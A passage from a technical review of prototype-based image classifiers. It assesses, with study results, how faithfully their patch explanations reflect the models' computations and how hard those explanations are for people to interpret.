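If the blanked pixels had no influence, the two maps would be identical and the loss would be zero. The extra pass makes training about 40% slower.

A second measure, masking augmentation, adds almost no overhead. In half the training photographs, it selects one to six random rectangles and either fills them with grey or noise or adds noise to what is there. Each rectangle is between 10% and 50% of the photograph's width and height. A network trained this way can't rely on the whole bird being visible.

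The table gives the version of each model that the benchmark paper selected as best.

| Model with compensation | Location change | Activation change | Rank change | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 8.5% | 1.7% | 1.6 | 76.5%, 74.0% |
| TesNet | 9.0% | 0.1% | 0.4 | 82.6%, 81.5% |
| ProtoPool | 30.0% | 8.4% | 4.1 | 81.2%, 77.4% |
| ProtoTree | 20.7% | 1.7% | 6.2 | 82.9%, 78.0% |

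ProtoPNet improved the most, with no loss of accuracy on unaltered photographs. ProtoPool hardly improved. TesNet's best version used masking alone. (The paper gives TesNet's accuracy change as 1.9 points, although the two accuracies it lists differ by 1.1.)

On birds, masking alone cut ProtoPNet's activation change from 23.7% to 5.0% and raised accuracy to 78.6%. The alignment loss at its highest weight cut the activation change further, to 2.9%, but lowered accuracy to about 73%. On Stanford Cars, however, masking alone left ProtoPNet's activation change at 28.3%, and adding the alignment loss reduced it to 1.3%.

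These gains are real but somewhat overstated. The alignment loss uses the same 90th-percentile threshold as the benchmark, so the model trains on a task very close to the test. Training on noisy rectangles may also make a network harder to attack with noise in general, even if its boxes are no more accurate.

### Unnatural changes and the deletion test

A defender of the boxes could object that the altered images are unlike real photographs. Projected gradient descent makes small changes chosen to shift one score in one network. A cell might respond to those changes in the sky and still be unaffected by the sky in any real photograph.

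How much this objection matters depends on what the box means. If it means that the score depends only on the pixels inside, one successful attack refutes it, however strange the altered photograph. But a viewer probably takes it to mean that these pixels produced the score in this photograph, which could be true even if carefully chosen noise elsewhere could have lowered the score.

The deletion test of Xu-Darme and colleagues comes closer to answering the viewer's question. It takes a map that ranks pixels by their supposed importance to a score, blanks the highest-ranked pixels and measures how much of the score remains. If the map is right, the score should drop quickly. The test measures the score at the cell that originally matched best, so a good match elsewhere can't make up for the loss.

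They compared three maps. The first is the enlarged score map behind the usual box. ProtoPNet enlarges all the scores, while ProtoTree first sets every score except the highest to zero. The second, Smoothgrads, calculates how sensitive the score is to each pixel, averages the result over ten noisy copies of the photograph and multiplies it by the pixel values. The third, prototypical relevance propagation (PRP), traces the score back through the network's layers to the pixels. Unlike simple enlargement, Smoothgrads and PRP both take account of the network's weights.

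The test blanks 0.1% of the photograph at a time. It stops at 2% because networks can behave unpredictably on images that differ too much from their training data. Xu-Darme and colleagues then measure the area under the curve of remaining similarity, on a scale where 200 means deletion had no effect. Dividing their results by 200 gives the average share of the similarity score that remained. The table shows these shares for patches in test photographs, and a lower share is better.

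| Model | Photographs | Enlarged scores | Smoothgrads | PRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, VGG-19 | Cropped birds | 74.0% | 68.0% | 69.5% |
| ProtoPNet, ResNet-50 | Cropped birds | 71.0% | 66.0% | 60.5% |
| ProtoPNet, ResNet-50 | Cars | 88.0% | 70.5% | 68.0% |
| ProtoTree, ResNet-50 | Full bird photographs | 95.0% | 82.0% | 65.0% |
| ProtoTree, ResNet-50 | Cars | 90.5% | 84.0% | 71.0% |

The enlarged map did worst in every row. The gap is small for cropped birds, probably because the bird fills so much of the picture that even an inaccurate map covers something important. The gap is large for ProtoTree on full photographs, where deleting the pixels that the enlarged map ranks highest left 95% of the score.

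In a "this looks like that" explanation, the boxes on the training photographs can mark the wrong place, just as those on the image being classified can. For ProtoTree's bird prototypes, 98% of the score remained with the enlarged map and 76.5% with PRP.

Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues give an unusually clear example in *Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*, a supplement to the main paper. Deleting pixels according to the enlarged map had almost no effect on the score, while deleting 1% of the image according to Smoothgrads, or 0.3% according to PRP, reduced it to about 15%. The averages show that the difference is much less clear in most cases.

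The deletion test addresses much of the objection about unnatural inputs. Blanked pixels are unnatural too, but nobody tunes them to defeat the network, and the test does the same kind of damage for all three maps. The comparison may still be biased, because Smoothgrads and PRP tend to pick scattered pixels, while the enlarged map picks a compact blob. Scattered holes may disturb a network more than a single hole of the same area, even after the slight blurring that Xu-Darme and colleagues apply to both maps. A control with randomly scattered holes would show whether they do.

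The test also stops at 2% of the photograph, whereas ProtoPNet's box covers at least 5%. It shows that the enlarged map ranks pixels badly, but some of the important pixels could still lie elsewhere in the box. The benchmark of Sacha and colleagues addresses that possibility because it lowers the score while leaving the entire box untouched.

### How large the influential area is

Xu-Darme and colleagues also used deletion to estimate the effective receptive field. They ranked the pixels of the training photographs with PRP and deleted up to 10% of the area. For ProtoPNet with ResNet-50, the prototype's score fell below a fifth of its original value before they had deleted 2%. For ProtoTree, and for ProtoPNet with VGG-19, they had to delete about 7% to get the same drop.

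Two per cent of the photograph is about 1,000 pixels, roughly the area of one 32 × 32 square. So ProtoPNet's score can depend heavily on a small area even when every pixel can affect it. But the enlarged map doesn't reliably mark that area.

Xu-Darme and colleagues interpret ProtoTree's slower decline as a sign that its prototypes have larger effective fields. But ProtoTree also computes similarity differently, as exp(−d²), which is much flatter near a perfect match, so the same change in the vector lowers its score much less than ProtoPNet's. For example, if deletion moves a cell from a perfect match to a squared distance of 0.31, ProtoTree's score falls from 1 to 0.73. With ε at 0.0001, ProtoPNet's falls from 9.2 to 1.4, which is 16% of its original value.

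The comparison between VGG-19 and ResNet-50 is cleaner because both use ProtoPNet's formula. VGG-19 has the smaller theoretical receptive field but appears to have the larger effective one. This makes it harder to attribute VGG's better benchmark results to its smaller theoretical field alone, although the benchmark used VGG-16 and a different test. A cell can't use anything outside its theoretical field, but the size of that field is a poor guide to how much of the image the cell uses.

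### How a wrong box can suggest a background bias

Some boxes in patch explanations fall on branches or sky, so viewers are likely to suspect that the model has learned to recognise birds by their surroundings. Xu-Darme and colleagues tested this using the bird outlines that come with CUB. They took the top 2% of pixels from each map and counted a patch as background if less than 5% of those pixels fell on the bird. Each pair in the table gives the share counted as background, first for prototypes and then for patches in test photographs.

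| Model | Enlarged scores | Smoothgrads | PRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree, ResNet-50 | 35.4%, 51.9% | 8.7%, 14.5% | 0.5%, 0.5% |
| ProtoPNet, ResNet-50 | 2.0%, 8.8% | 1.0%, 6.1% | 1.3%, 8.0% |
| ProtoPNet, VGG-19 | 15.4%, 23.3% | 11.35%, 19.9% | 10.0%, 16.6% |

In ProtoTree's usual display, more than a third of the prototypes and half of the matches in test photographs show background, but only one prototype does when the patches are drawn with PRP. The model, its scores and its labels are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how the designer draws the patch.

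This kind of error could do practical harm. A developer who removed every prototype that seemed to show background would discard a third of ProtoTree's prototypes, even though nearly all of those discarded respond at least partly to the bird.

It is safe to conclude that the enlarged map greatly exaggerates ProtoTree's reliance on background, but the exact amount is uncertain. PRP isn't the ground truth, and Smoothgrads puts 14.5% of ProtoTree's test patches on the background, 29 times PRP's figure. The 5% threshold is also generous, since a patch counts as being on the bird even if 94% of its top pixels are background. For ProtoPNet on cropped photographs, all three maps roughly agree, and with VGG-19 even PRP places one test patch in six on the background, so its reliance on background may well be real.

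A wrong box can also hide a bias, because it can mark the bird when the model used something else in the image. Xu-Darme and colleagues cite earlier work in which ProtoPNet's display concealed a model's reliance on an artefact, such as a watermark, that happened to appear with one class.

The problem probably extends to other models, since ProtoPShare, ProtoPool, Deformable ProtoPNet and TesNet inherited their display code from ProtoPNet.

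### Whether whole-image methods can take the same test

Whole-image methods have no equivalent test, because they mark no region. Xu-Darme and colleagues left them out of their study for this reason, describing the relationship between a full image and its single vector as "trivial". If one applied the misalignment benchmark to these methods, the box would cover the whole photograph, leaving no pixels outside it to alter. Every whole-image method would therefore get a perfect score of zero, even one that matched bird photographs entirely by background details such as twigs.

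Researchers can still test what a whole-image match depends on. They could blank the background, using the outlines in CUB, and check whether the same training photographs remain the nearest neighbours. Elhadri and colleagues suggest changing a property such as colour and seeing whether a prototype still responds. This works for whole images as well as patches because it doesn't require a location. But such tests examine the model and don't check a claim made in the explanation itself, as the deletion test does.

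A whole-image explanation with an added heat map includes a claim about location, so the deletion test applies. For a pooled comparison, the map can show exactly how much each cell contributes to the match. But drawing that map on the photograph requires the same assumption as drawing ProtoPNet's box, that each cell describes only the pixels underneath it.

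## Methods that tie the marked patch to the computation

A designer can avoid assuming that each cell describes only the pixels underneath it. One way is to leave the model unchanged and calculate which pixels produced a score. A more cautious way is to mark every pixel that could have affected the score. The most drastic way is to build the network so that each vector depends on only a small part of the photograph.

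### Tracing a score back to the pixels

Prototypical relevance propagation (PRP) leaves the trained model unchanged. Gautam, Höhne and colleagues (2021), in *This looks more like that*, adapted it from layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that divides a network's output among the units that contributed to it, one layer at a time. For ProtoPNet, it works as follows:

1. The cell that matched best receives the whole similarity score, and the other 48 cells receive nothing.
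2. The method divides that score among the 128 numbers in the cell's vector. Each number's share is proportional to 1/(d + ε), where d is its squared difference from the corresponding number in the prototype.
3. Each unit passes its share back to its inputs in proportion to their positive contributions, and this repeats until the shares reach the pixels.

Suppose the score is 4 and the vector has two numbers, with squared differences of 0.01 and 0.04. Ignoring ε, their shares of the score are 3.2 and 0.8. If three inputs contributed 3, 1 and −2 to the first number, they receive 2.4, 0.8 and 0 of its 3.2.

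The second step works poorly when PRP is applied to the prototype's own training photograph. After projection, the prototype and the cell are identical, so every difference is zero and all 128 numbers get equal shares. A number that distinguishes the species gets the same share as one that is the same for every bird.

Gautam and colleagues compared PRP with the usual enlarged map by taking a random image and restoring the real pixels, starting with those each method ranked most important. The similarity score rose faster with PRP's order.

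Gautam and colleagues also used PRP to examine a model with a known flaw. They pasted a yellow square, like a sticky note, on every stop sign in a training set of traffic signs, and trained a ProtoPNet on the altered set. The usual maps suggested that two of the ten stop-sign prototypes had learned part of the square, so the researchers removed those two and retrained the final weights.

| Model | Stop signs with the square | Stop signs without it |
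|---|---|---|
| All ten prototypes | 100% | 6.5% |
| Two prototypes removed | 21.6% | 38.2% |
| Final weights retrained | 88.8% | 38.2% |

Removing the two prototypes seemed to have largely worked until the retraining. The retraining changed only the weights, so the remaining prototypes must also have contained information about the square. This evidence is strong because it doesn't depend on any heat map.

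In another version, only half of the training stop signs had the square. In the usual maps, two prototypes again appeared to respond to the square, but removing them left accuracy on marked signs at 100%. In the PRP maps, all ten prototypes responded to it to some degree. Two of the ten also scored highly on random noise, so a PRP map can highlight a sensible-looking object even when the prototype has learned nothing specific.

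ProtoPNet includes a procedure for pruning prototypes that seem to show background. Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, found that this pruning removed about 108 of the 2,000 prototypes for CUB and lowered accuracy from 70.2% to 69.1%. By their measurements, the pruned model's prototypes focused on the bird to nearly the same degree as the original's. Deleting suspicious prototypes is therefore a poor fix, even when there is good reason to suspect them.

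PRP doesn't reduce accuracy, because it doesn't change the model. But it takes a lot of computation, and each type of network needs its own implementation. It also can't stop distant pixels from affecting the score.

### Six axioms for dividing up a score

Different methods can divide the same score among the pixels differently. In *Keep the Faith*, Wolf, Bongratz and colleagues (2023) judge such methods by six axioms from earlier work on neural networks. They call a method faithful only if it satisfies all six, and argue that ProtoPNet breaks four.

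| Axiom | What it requires | ProtoPNet |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | If changing a pixel changes the output, the pixel's share is not zero | Breaks it, because the 95th-percentile threshold discards pixels that had an effect |
| Dummy | If a pixel never affects the output, its share is zero | Breaks it, because enlargement can mark such pixels |
| Completeness | The shares add up to the difference in output between two inputs | Breaks it, because the score comes from one cell while the map shows all of them |
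| Linearity | If a model is a weighted sum of other models, so are its shares | Breaks it, because of the logarithm between distance and score |
| Implementation invariance | Two models with the same output for every input get the same shares | Not among the four |
| Symmetry | If swapping two pixels never changes the output, their shares are equal | Not among the four |

The proof for the dummy axiom uses a tiny network with two convolutional layers. Every filter weight is zero except the one in the top left corner, so each layer moves the image down and to the right. If only the top left pixel of a 3 × 3 input is active, only the bottom right cell of the 2 × 2 output is active. Enlarging that output marks the bottom right of the input, which had no effect on it. This proves that enlargement can fail, but it may rarely fail so badly in trained networks, because pixels near the centre of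 a receptive field usually have the most influence.

ProtoPNet's maps arguably violate implementation invariance too, because transposing the feature map, as Carmichael and colleagues describe, changes the boxes while leaving the output for every input the same.

Wolf and colleagues replace the maps with Shapley values, which come from game theory and satisfy all six axioms. A pixel's Shapley value is the average change in the output when that pixel is revealed, taken over all possible sets of other visible pixels. Hidden pixels take a baseline value.

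Suppose an output is 0 when both halves of a photograph are hidden, 1 when only the left half is visible, 2 when only the right half is visible and 5 when both are visible. Adding the left half raises the output by 1 if the right half is hidden and by 3 if it is visible, so its Shapley value is the average, 2. The right half's value is the average of 2 and 4, which is 3. The two values add up to 5, as completeness requires.

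Computing exact Shapley values for a whole photograph is infeasible because the number of pixel sets doubles with each additional pixel. Wolf and colleagues' procedure, ProtoPFaith, estimates the values by passing a mean and a variance through the network for each pixel. These estimates satisfy the Shapley axioms only approximately. Shapley values also depend on the choice of baseline.

ProtoPFaith works with a trained ProtoPNet that has two small modifications. The modified network uses the squared distance directly, without the logarithm, and clips the numbers in each vector to between 0 and 1. On CUB, it had a balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over species) of 72.0%.

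To test the maps, Wolf and colleagues took the training image behind each prototype, whose distance from the prototype is zero. They removed the most important pixels according to each map and measured how much the distance grew. On birds, dogs and chest X-rays, it grew more than 1,000 times as much with ProtoPFaith's map as with ProtoPNet's.

The gap is very large partly because it is measured in raw distance. ProtoPNet normally uses a logarithmic score, so a tiny change in distance can greatly affect the original model. If the squared distance rose from 0 to only 0.0015, the score would fall from 9.2 to 6.4.

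ProtoPFaith's maps are hard to read because they spread over most of the photograph, including large areas of background. Wolf and colleagues conclude that the prototypes encode most of the image, and they accept that a map can be more faithful but harder to interpret. On pneumonia X-rays, the usual maps placed almost every prototype in the background, while ProtoPFaith's maps included parts of the lungs, but also the heart and spine.

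This seems to conflict with Xu-Darme and colleagues' finding that removing under 2% of the photograph eliminated most of a ProtoPNet score. Both can be true if a few pixels have large effects and many others have small ones. A compact box would then leave out the small effects, while a complete map would make the large ones harder to pick out.

### Marking every pixel a cell can depend on

PixPNet, a model by Carmichael and colleagues, marks all the pixels that could have affected the match rather than estimating which ones did. It calculates the exact receptive field of every cell, gives each pixel in that field the cell's similarity score, and keeps the highest score where fields overlap. No pixel outside the winning cell's field can have contributed to that cell's score.

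If every cell can depend on every pixel, this map gives the entire photograph the same value, which is accurate but useless. PixPNet therefore needs a network with small receptive fields, which Carmichael and colleagues get by cutting standard networks off at an earlier layer. The smallest version in their main results has an average receptive field of 9.7% of the photograph, about the area of a square 70 pixels wide. That is nearly twice the area of ProtoPNet's smallest box, and the map doesn't show which pixels inside the field mattered.

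PixPNet also adds up the ten scores for a class without weighting them. The ten scores shown therefore determine the class total exactly, whereas ProtoPNet's total depends on 2,000 scores and 2,000 weights.

Like Gautam and colleagues, Carmichael and colleagues compared the maps by restoring the photograph's pixels to a random image. They recorded how much of the photograph they had to restore to recover the original score.

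| Network | Average receptive field | PixPNet's map | PRP | Enlarged scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-13, cut early | 9.7% | 13.0% | not run | 84.1% |
| ResNet-18, cut early | 15.4% | 4.1% | 25.4% | 96.8% |
| ResNet-50, cut late | 69.8% | 72.8% | 100% | 97.8% |

The test favours PixPNet's map by design, because restoring a cell's entire receptive field must restore its score. PRP's map may omit a few pixels with small effects, so restoring only the pixels it marks may never quite recover the original score.

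A second measure, which follows the score throughout the restoration, should be less sensitive to those last few pixels. PRP still did worse than the enlarged map on this measure for ResNet-50 (0.34 against 0.42), while PixPNet's map scored 0.58. This contradicts the results of Gautam and colleagues, who ran a similar test on traffic signs with a different network. Scattered pixels on a random background may give some networks too little of a pattern to recognise. PRP's advantage over enlargement therefore seems to depend on the network and the test.

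### What a smaller receptive field costs

A 70-pixel square can contain a bird's head, but probably not enough of the bird to show how long its tail is relative to its body. One would expect a network with small receptive fields to lose this information and make more mistakes. Carmichael and colleagues cut three VGG networks off both before and after the fifth block, so their results on full CUB photographs allow a fairly direct check.

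| Network | Field, early cut | Accuracy, early cut | Field, late cut | Accuracy, late cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-13 | 9.7% | 75.3% | 33.5% | 78.1% |
| VGG-16 | 15.7% | 76.4% | 52.5% | 79.8% |
| VGG-19 | 22.8% | 77.1% | 70.4% | 80.1% |

Each network was about three points less accurate with the smaller field. VGG-11, the least accurate VGG version, scored 72.9% with a field of 8.3%, while a ResNeXt whose field covered the whole photograph scored 81.8%.

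Some of this loss comes from the smaller field, and some comes from the layers that an early cut removes. ResNet-18 and VGG-16 had almost the same average field when cut early, but ResNet-18 scored 57.2% and VGG-16 scored 76.4%, so accuracy depends at least as much on how well the network can process the pixels as on how many it uses.

The loss can be smaller with stronger features. Tomczyk and colleagues found a loss of only 0.7 points with a very large DINOv2. Their pair terms also recover some of the context that a single part lacks.

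Comparisons with older models probably overstate the accuracy lost by tying the marked patch to the computation. Carmichael and colleagues found that ProtoPNet's code lets test accuracy influence training, and that none of the extensions they reviewed used a separate validation set in their published code. PixPNet uses one. With VGG-19, it reaches 80.1% accuracy on full photographs, close to the 80.2% they list for ProtoPNet on cropped ones, and the ProtoPNet figure may be somewhat inflated.

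### Encoding each crop separately

*ProtoMask* (Meinert, Schlinge and colleagues, 2025) keeps a full-depth network but cuts up the photograph before the network processes it. SAM2, a general-purpose segmentation model, outlines regions. ProtoMask enlarges the rectangle around each region (11 per photograph for CUB) and passes it separately through ResNet-50, which produces one vector per crop. It then finds the best match for each prototype among these vectors, and PRP draws a finer map inside the matching crop.

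Pixels outside the crop can affect its vector only by influencing where SAM2 draws the outline. Any errors in PRP's details stay inside the crop.

Meinert and colleagues compared ProtoMask with three patch models, all built on ResNet-50. For the five best-matching prototypes in each CUB photograph, they used PRP to measure three properties. Consistency is how reliably the same body parts fall inside a prototype's box, background is the share of the marked area that falls outside the bird, and separation is how little the boxes of different prototypes overlap.

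| Model | Photographs | Accuracy | Consistency | Background | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoMask | Full | 73.0% | 6.1% | 29.6% | 21.6% |
| PIP-Net | Full | 71.8% | 45.6% | 77.2% | 83.5% |
| PIP-Net | Cropped to the bird | 74.4% | 48.3% | 62.2% | 86.8% |
| ProtoPNet | Full | 63.5% | 63.9% | 55.7% | 53.0% |
| ProtoPNet | Cropped to the bird | 68.6% | 47.1% | 25.8% | 55.0% |
| ProtoPool | Full | 67.2% | 54.5% | 54.6% | 50.6% |
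| ProtoPool | Cropped to the bird | 67.7% | 31.3% | 72.8% | 28.5% |

ProtoMask had the highest accuracy on full photographs, so limiting what a vector depends on doesn't always lower accuracy. But its crops are often large, and its maps covered 42.6% of the bird on average, compared with 10.1% for ProtoPNet on cropped photographs. Its low separation also suggests that several prototypes used the same crop, which may often have been the whole bird. ProtoMask seems to have kept its accuracy by giving up much of the detail that patch prototypes are supposed to provide. Scaling up the crops probably also helped accuracy, because it lets the network process the bird at a higher resolution.

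Meinert and colleagues attribute the poor consistency to the segmentation. SAM2 rarely outlines the same parts in different photographs, and within a species, masks with the same meaning recurred in only about 9% of cases. With a second segmentation method, SLIT, accuracy on CUB fell to 60.1%. On Stanford Cars, ProtoMask with SAM2 scored 80.8%, while PIP-Net scored 82.2% on full photographs and 86.2% on cropped ones.

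MedicalPatchNet (2025) also scores patches separately, so its explanation can identify the patch that raised a score. The explanation isn't case-based, however, because it shows no training cases, and viewers can't see from it what the patch resembled.

### Where the rankings agree and conflict

Janusz and colleagues reported the most recent misalignment results, from applying the attack on pixels outside the box to ProtoQuant. With ConvNeXt-Tiny, ProtoQuant had a location change of 11.7% and an activation change of 6.8%. The attacked prototype fell only 0.34 places in the ranking on average, and accuracy fell from 87.9% to 86.2%. The table ranks ProtoQuant, with 1 as the best result, against the four models that Sacha and colleagues tested with ResNet-34.

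| Model | Location change | Activation change | Rank change | Accuracy change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoQuant | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| TesNet | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| ProtoPool | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| ProtoTree | 4 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| ProtoPNet | 3 | 5 | 5 | 4 |

(For ProtoTree, the ranks use the original benchmark's figures, because Janusz and colleagues' table repeats most of ProtoPNet's row.)

ProtoQuant and TesNet do well on most measures, and ProtoPNet does badly on most. ProtoQuant's lead may be partly due to its newer network. The clearest conflict between measures is in ProtoTree, which has the second-smallest change in activation but the largest fall in accuracy. As with InfoDisent, one prototype's activation can stay stable while the label, which depends on many prototypes, changes. ProtoTree is also a decision tree, so a change at one question can send the photograph down a different branch.

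The ranking by consistency is less stable. Carmichael and colleagues list scores of 63.1% for TesNet, 35.7% for ProtoPool, 24.9% for ProtoPNet and 21.5% for ProtoTree, most of which fits the misalignment results. In Meinert and colleagues' results, however, ProtoPNet scores higher than ProtoPool on both full and cropped photographs. PIP-Net scores slightly higher than both on cropped photographs and lower than both on full ones.

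The two studies measure consistency differently. In the scores that Carmichael and colleagues list, a prototype is consistent if a box of 72 × 72 pixels contains the same part in at least 80% of photographs. Meinert and colleagues average over the parts inside the smallest rectangle around PRP's top pixels. A few scattered pixels can stretch that rectangle over most of the bird, so a prototype can appear consistent without following any one part. The results also vary between training runs. ProtoPNet's 47.1% on cropped photographs has a standard deviation of 8.3 points, so its difference from PIP-Net is weak evidence that either model is more consistent.

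Schlinge and colleagues agree with Meinert and colleagues about accuracy on cropped CUB photographs, with 74.0% for PIP-Net, 70.2% for ProtoPNet and 67.3% for ProtoPool. They also found that PIP-Net's prototypes marked the most distinct places and changed least under noise, blur and image compression. The agreement is only modest support because the studies share authors, code and much of their training setup. That setup also handicaps PIP-Net, since both studies used a 7 × 7 grid instead of its original 28 × 28. Janusz and colleagues list 82.0% for PIP-Net with ResNet-50.

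PIP-Net's results also show that well-separated, fairly consistent prototypes can still mark mostly background. On cropped photographs, 62.2% of the area they marked lay off the bird. PIP-Net may rely on the background, or PRP may be following the bird's outline. Meinert and colleagues consider the second explanation possible because relevance was about equally strong on and off the bird.

The attack barely changed the scores or accuracy of ProtoQuant's transformer version, even though each of its patch vectors can draw on the whole photograph. This does not establish that the model avoids the trade-off between accurate boxes and useful context, because a patch vector that describes the whole bird could also be very stable if the attack leaves the bird recognisable. The benchmark would then give a good result to a box around the head even if the score depended on the entire bird. Using a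 small receptive field prevents this, but it lowered the VGG networks' results by about three points.

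## What the viewer has to work out

Even a box that marks exactly the right pixels leaves the viewer with work to do. Suppose an explanation pairs the head of a sparrow in a new photograph with the head of a training sparrow. The viewer still has to decide what the two heads have in common and how much the match matters for the label. Interpretive cost is everything a viewer must read, compare and infer to understand an explanation. It comes from three tasks:

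1. Finding the region that produced the match.
2. Identifying the property that the matched images or regions share.
3. Combining the items shown into a reason for the label.

The effort an explanation takes to interpret is separate from its fidelity to the classifier. A list of all 2,000 of ProtoPNet's scores and weights would fully account for a class total, but hardly anyone could use it. A viewer can look at five photographs of sparrows in seconds, even if the classifier never used them.

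### How the formats divide the work

Five whole photographs give no indication of which region mattered. Looking for what they have in common may not help, because each neighbour's vote depends on its own distance from the input. If one bird sits on a twig and another stands on snow, the background could still matter, since the first photograph might be close because of the twig and the second because of the plumage. A feature that all five share need not explain any of the votes.

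A patch narrows down the region the model compared, but the viewer still has to work out which property matched. In one example from *This Looks Like Those* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), ProtoPool matches the head of a brown thrasher with the blue head of a barn swallow. The match can hardly be based on colour, but the patches don't show whether it was based on the outline, the eye or something else. In another match for the same bird, the viewer can't tell whether the model compared the belly or the background. Other subjects can be harder to interpret than birds, as in Elhadri and colleagues' example of a ProtoPNet for neighbourhood house prices, whose large patches each cover several elements of the scene.

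Patches also give the viewer more to combine. According to *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021), a full ProtoPNet explanation of one predicted species contains ten prototypes, each with its source photograph, a heat map, a score and a weight. That makes 50 items, compared with five photographs and a percentage for a nearest-neighbour vote. PIP-Net's sparse scoring sheet is shorter, with about four prototypes for the predicted species.

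| Task | Five whole photographs | Ten patch matches |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the region | Open | Narrowed to a box, if the box is accurate |
| Identifying the property | Open, for the bird and its setting | Open, but usually for one part of the bird |
| Combining the items | Count votes | Weigh ten scores, some of them for the same part |

Kim and colleagues had to simplify both patch methods they tested before people could use them. For ProtoPNet, they removed most of the technical details and kept the matches. ProtoTree's bird model has 511 decision nodes, and a photograph passes through up to ten of them. People in pilot studies found this overwhelming, so the final version showed the path up to the last two decisions and asked participants to make those themselves.

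Even after these changes, the ProtoPNet studies took 13.6 minutes on average and the ProtoTree studies 10.4. Studies of GradCAM, which draws one heat map on the input and shows no training images, took 6.9 minutes. Some of the difference comes from the tasks, since participants in the ProtoPNet studies also rated the similarity of every match.

### Similar to the network and similar to a person

The viewer can identify the shared property only if the network's measure of similarity matches what the viewer sees as similar. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) argue in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* that ProtoPNet's explanations depend on this. When one person explains a decision by pointing out a resemblance, the listener understands it only if they see the resemblance for the same reasons. If a network's similarity scores depend on something else, the viewer would have to interpret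 its latent vectors, which people can't read.

They therefore require ProtoPNet to score two patches as similar if and only if a human would see them as similar. They tested each direction of this requirement with an experiment on CUB.

The first experiment used correctly labelled photographs in which a prototype matched a sensible place, such as a head prototype on the bird's head. The researchers then changed the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. In their main example, the best match moved to the bird's stomach, with a higher score than before, and the label stayed correct.

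Hoffmann and colleagues also found that such changes could move at least one of a photograph's five strongest matches to another place in 99.5% of 200 photographs with ResNet-18 and 93.0% with ResNet-34. Training the networks on deliberately altered images reduced these rates to 34.0% and 27.0%, but it also reduced accuracy on ordinary photographs from 75.8% to 56.3% for ResNet-18 and from 79.6% to 58.8% for ResNet-34.

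These results show a problem of interpretation more than of case or score fidelity. After the change, the network computes a high similarity between the stomach and the stored head and uses that score. The explanation reports this correctly, but a person can't see the resemblance.

Carefully crafted noise can be expected to mislead a neural network, as Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge, and most photographs contain no such noise. Their second experiment is closer to ordinary use. They chose half of the 200 species at random and saved the training photographs of those species as heavily compressed JPEGs, which leaves small artefacts that people barely notice. A dataset could acquire this pattern by accident if photographs of different species came from different sources.

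They then tested the networks on photographs with the same pattern of compression and on the original photographs.

| Accuracy on | ResNet-18 | ResNet-34 | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs compressed as in training | 80.19% | 82.14% | 81.08% |
| Original photographs | 44.75% | 46.12% | 49.60% |

The photographs of half the species are the same in both tests, so the whole drop in accuracy comes from the other half. If the two halves contain about the same number of photographs, accuracy on the affected species fell by 63 to 72 percentage points. The networks had evidently learned to use the artefacts, which narrow the choice to half of the species.

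The prototype matches also changed. In the examples, scores that were high for a compressed photograph dropped sharply for the original, and different prototypes scored highest. But a viewer who saw a compressed wing matched with another compressed wing would have attributed the match to the plumage rather than the compression.

Compressing random training photographs from every species largely removed the problem. Accuracy then differed by less than two points between the two tests, and the scores of the top prototypes still changed, but much less.

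A viewer can catch a shortcut of this kind when it is visible. Elhadri and colleagues describe a PIP-Net for skin lesions that learned prototypes of coloured patches, which appeared only in photographs of benign lesions. Anyone who looks at those prototypes can see the mistake. The explanations had much the same format in both cases, so this one is easier to interpret because the property is easier to see.

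### Whether the gap affects whole images

Hoffmann and colleagues' general claim covers any two inputs with similar latent vectors, and they list the autoencoder network of Li and colleagues among the methods it concerns. However, they tested only ProtoPNet.

The reasoning applies to whole images. A pooled vector comes from the same kind of network as the vector of a single cell, and people can't interpret either one. The ibex image that a whole-image classifier labelled "parachute" was close in latent space to images that no person would group with it by subject.

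The experiments apply only partly to whole-image explanations. These mark no region, so noise can't move a match from the head to the stomach, although it could still change which photographs are nearest. Averaging 49 cells would dilute a change confined to a few of them, but not compression artefacts, which occur all over a photograph, so whole-image methods may well be vulnerable to those artefacts.

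The closest existing evidence comes from Angelov and colleagues' fine-tuned network, which apparently relied on coloured squares in its training photographs. A viewer could at least have noticed the squares in the prototypes, but could not have noticed JPEG artefacts.

### How people rate prototypes and matches

Hoffmann and colleagues altered photographs to expose the gap between how similar images look to people and how similar the model scores them. Kim and colleagues looked for this gap in ordinary photographs. They asked participants to rate how similar each matched pair looked, then compared the ratings with the model's scores. For ProtoTree, the correlation was 0.06, so the ratings and scores were almost unrelated.

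The result for ProtoPNet is less clear. Its scores aren't comparable between photographs, so Kim and colleagues used rank correlation, which was −0.25 in one study and −0.52 in another. A negative correlation apparently means that people and the model agree, presumably because rank 1 is the best match. Neither correlation was statistically significant. But the reported p-values, 0.49 and 0.12, are what ten data points would give, and a correlation from ten points is significant only if it is beyond about −0.63. ProtoPNet's scores could therefore still agree moderately with people's ratings.

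Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, object to rating scales because people interpret the points differently, so they asked online workers to choose between two items. They also replaced ProtoPNet's rectangles with an outline around the most active area, since a rectangle can include much that the heat map doesn't highlight.

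The comparison covered six patch methods and a baseline, ACE, which groups similar image segments but does not classify images. Among the patch methods, SPARROW trains ProtoPNet's prototypes to be more distinct, and Deformable ProtoPNet lets the pieces of a prototype shift position. The photographs showed birds, cars, and seven groups of cats, dogs and similar animals.

In one experiment, Davoodi and colleagues showed workers two prototypes from different methods and asked them to pick the better one. The instructions defined a good prototype as one that marks relevant, identifying parts of the subject and nothing else. In a second experiment, workers saw two pairs, each containing a prototype and the matched region of the input, and picked the pair that was more alike. The researchers then repeated both experiments with two extra options, "both" and "none", to find out how many of the prototypes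 and pairs people considered acceptable.

| Method | Prototype preferred | Prototype acceptable | Match preferred | Match acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 73.26% | 95.18% | 71.88% | 42.98% |
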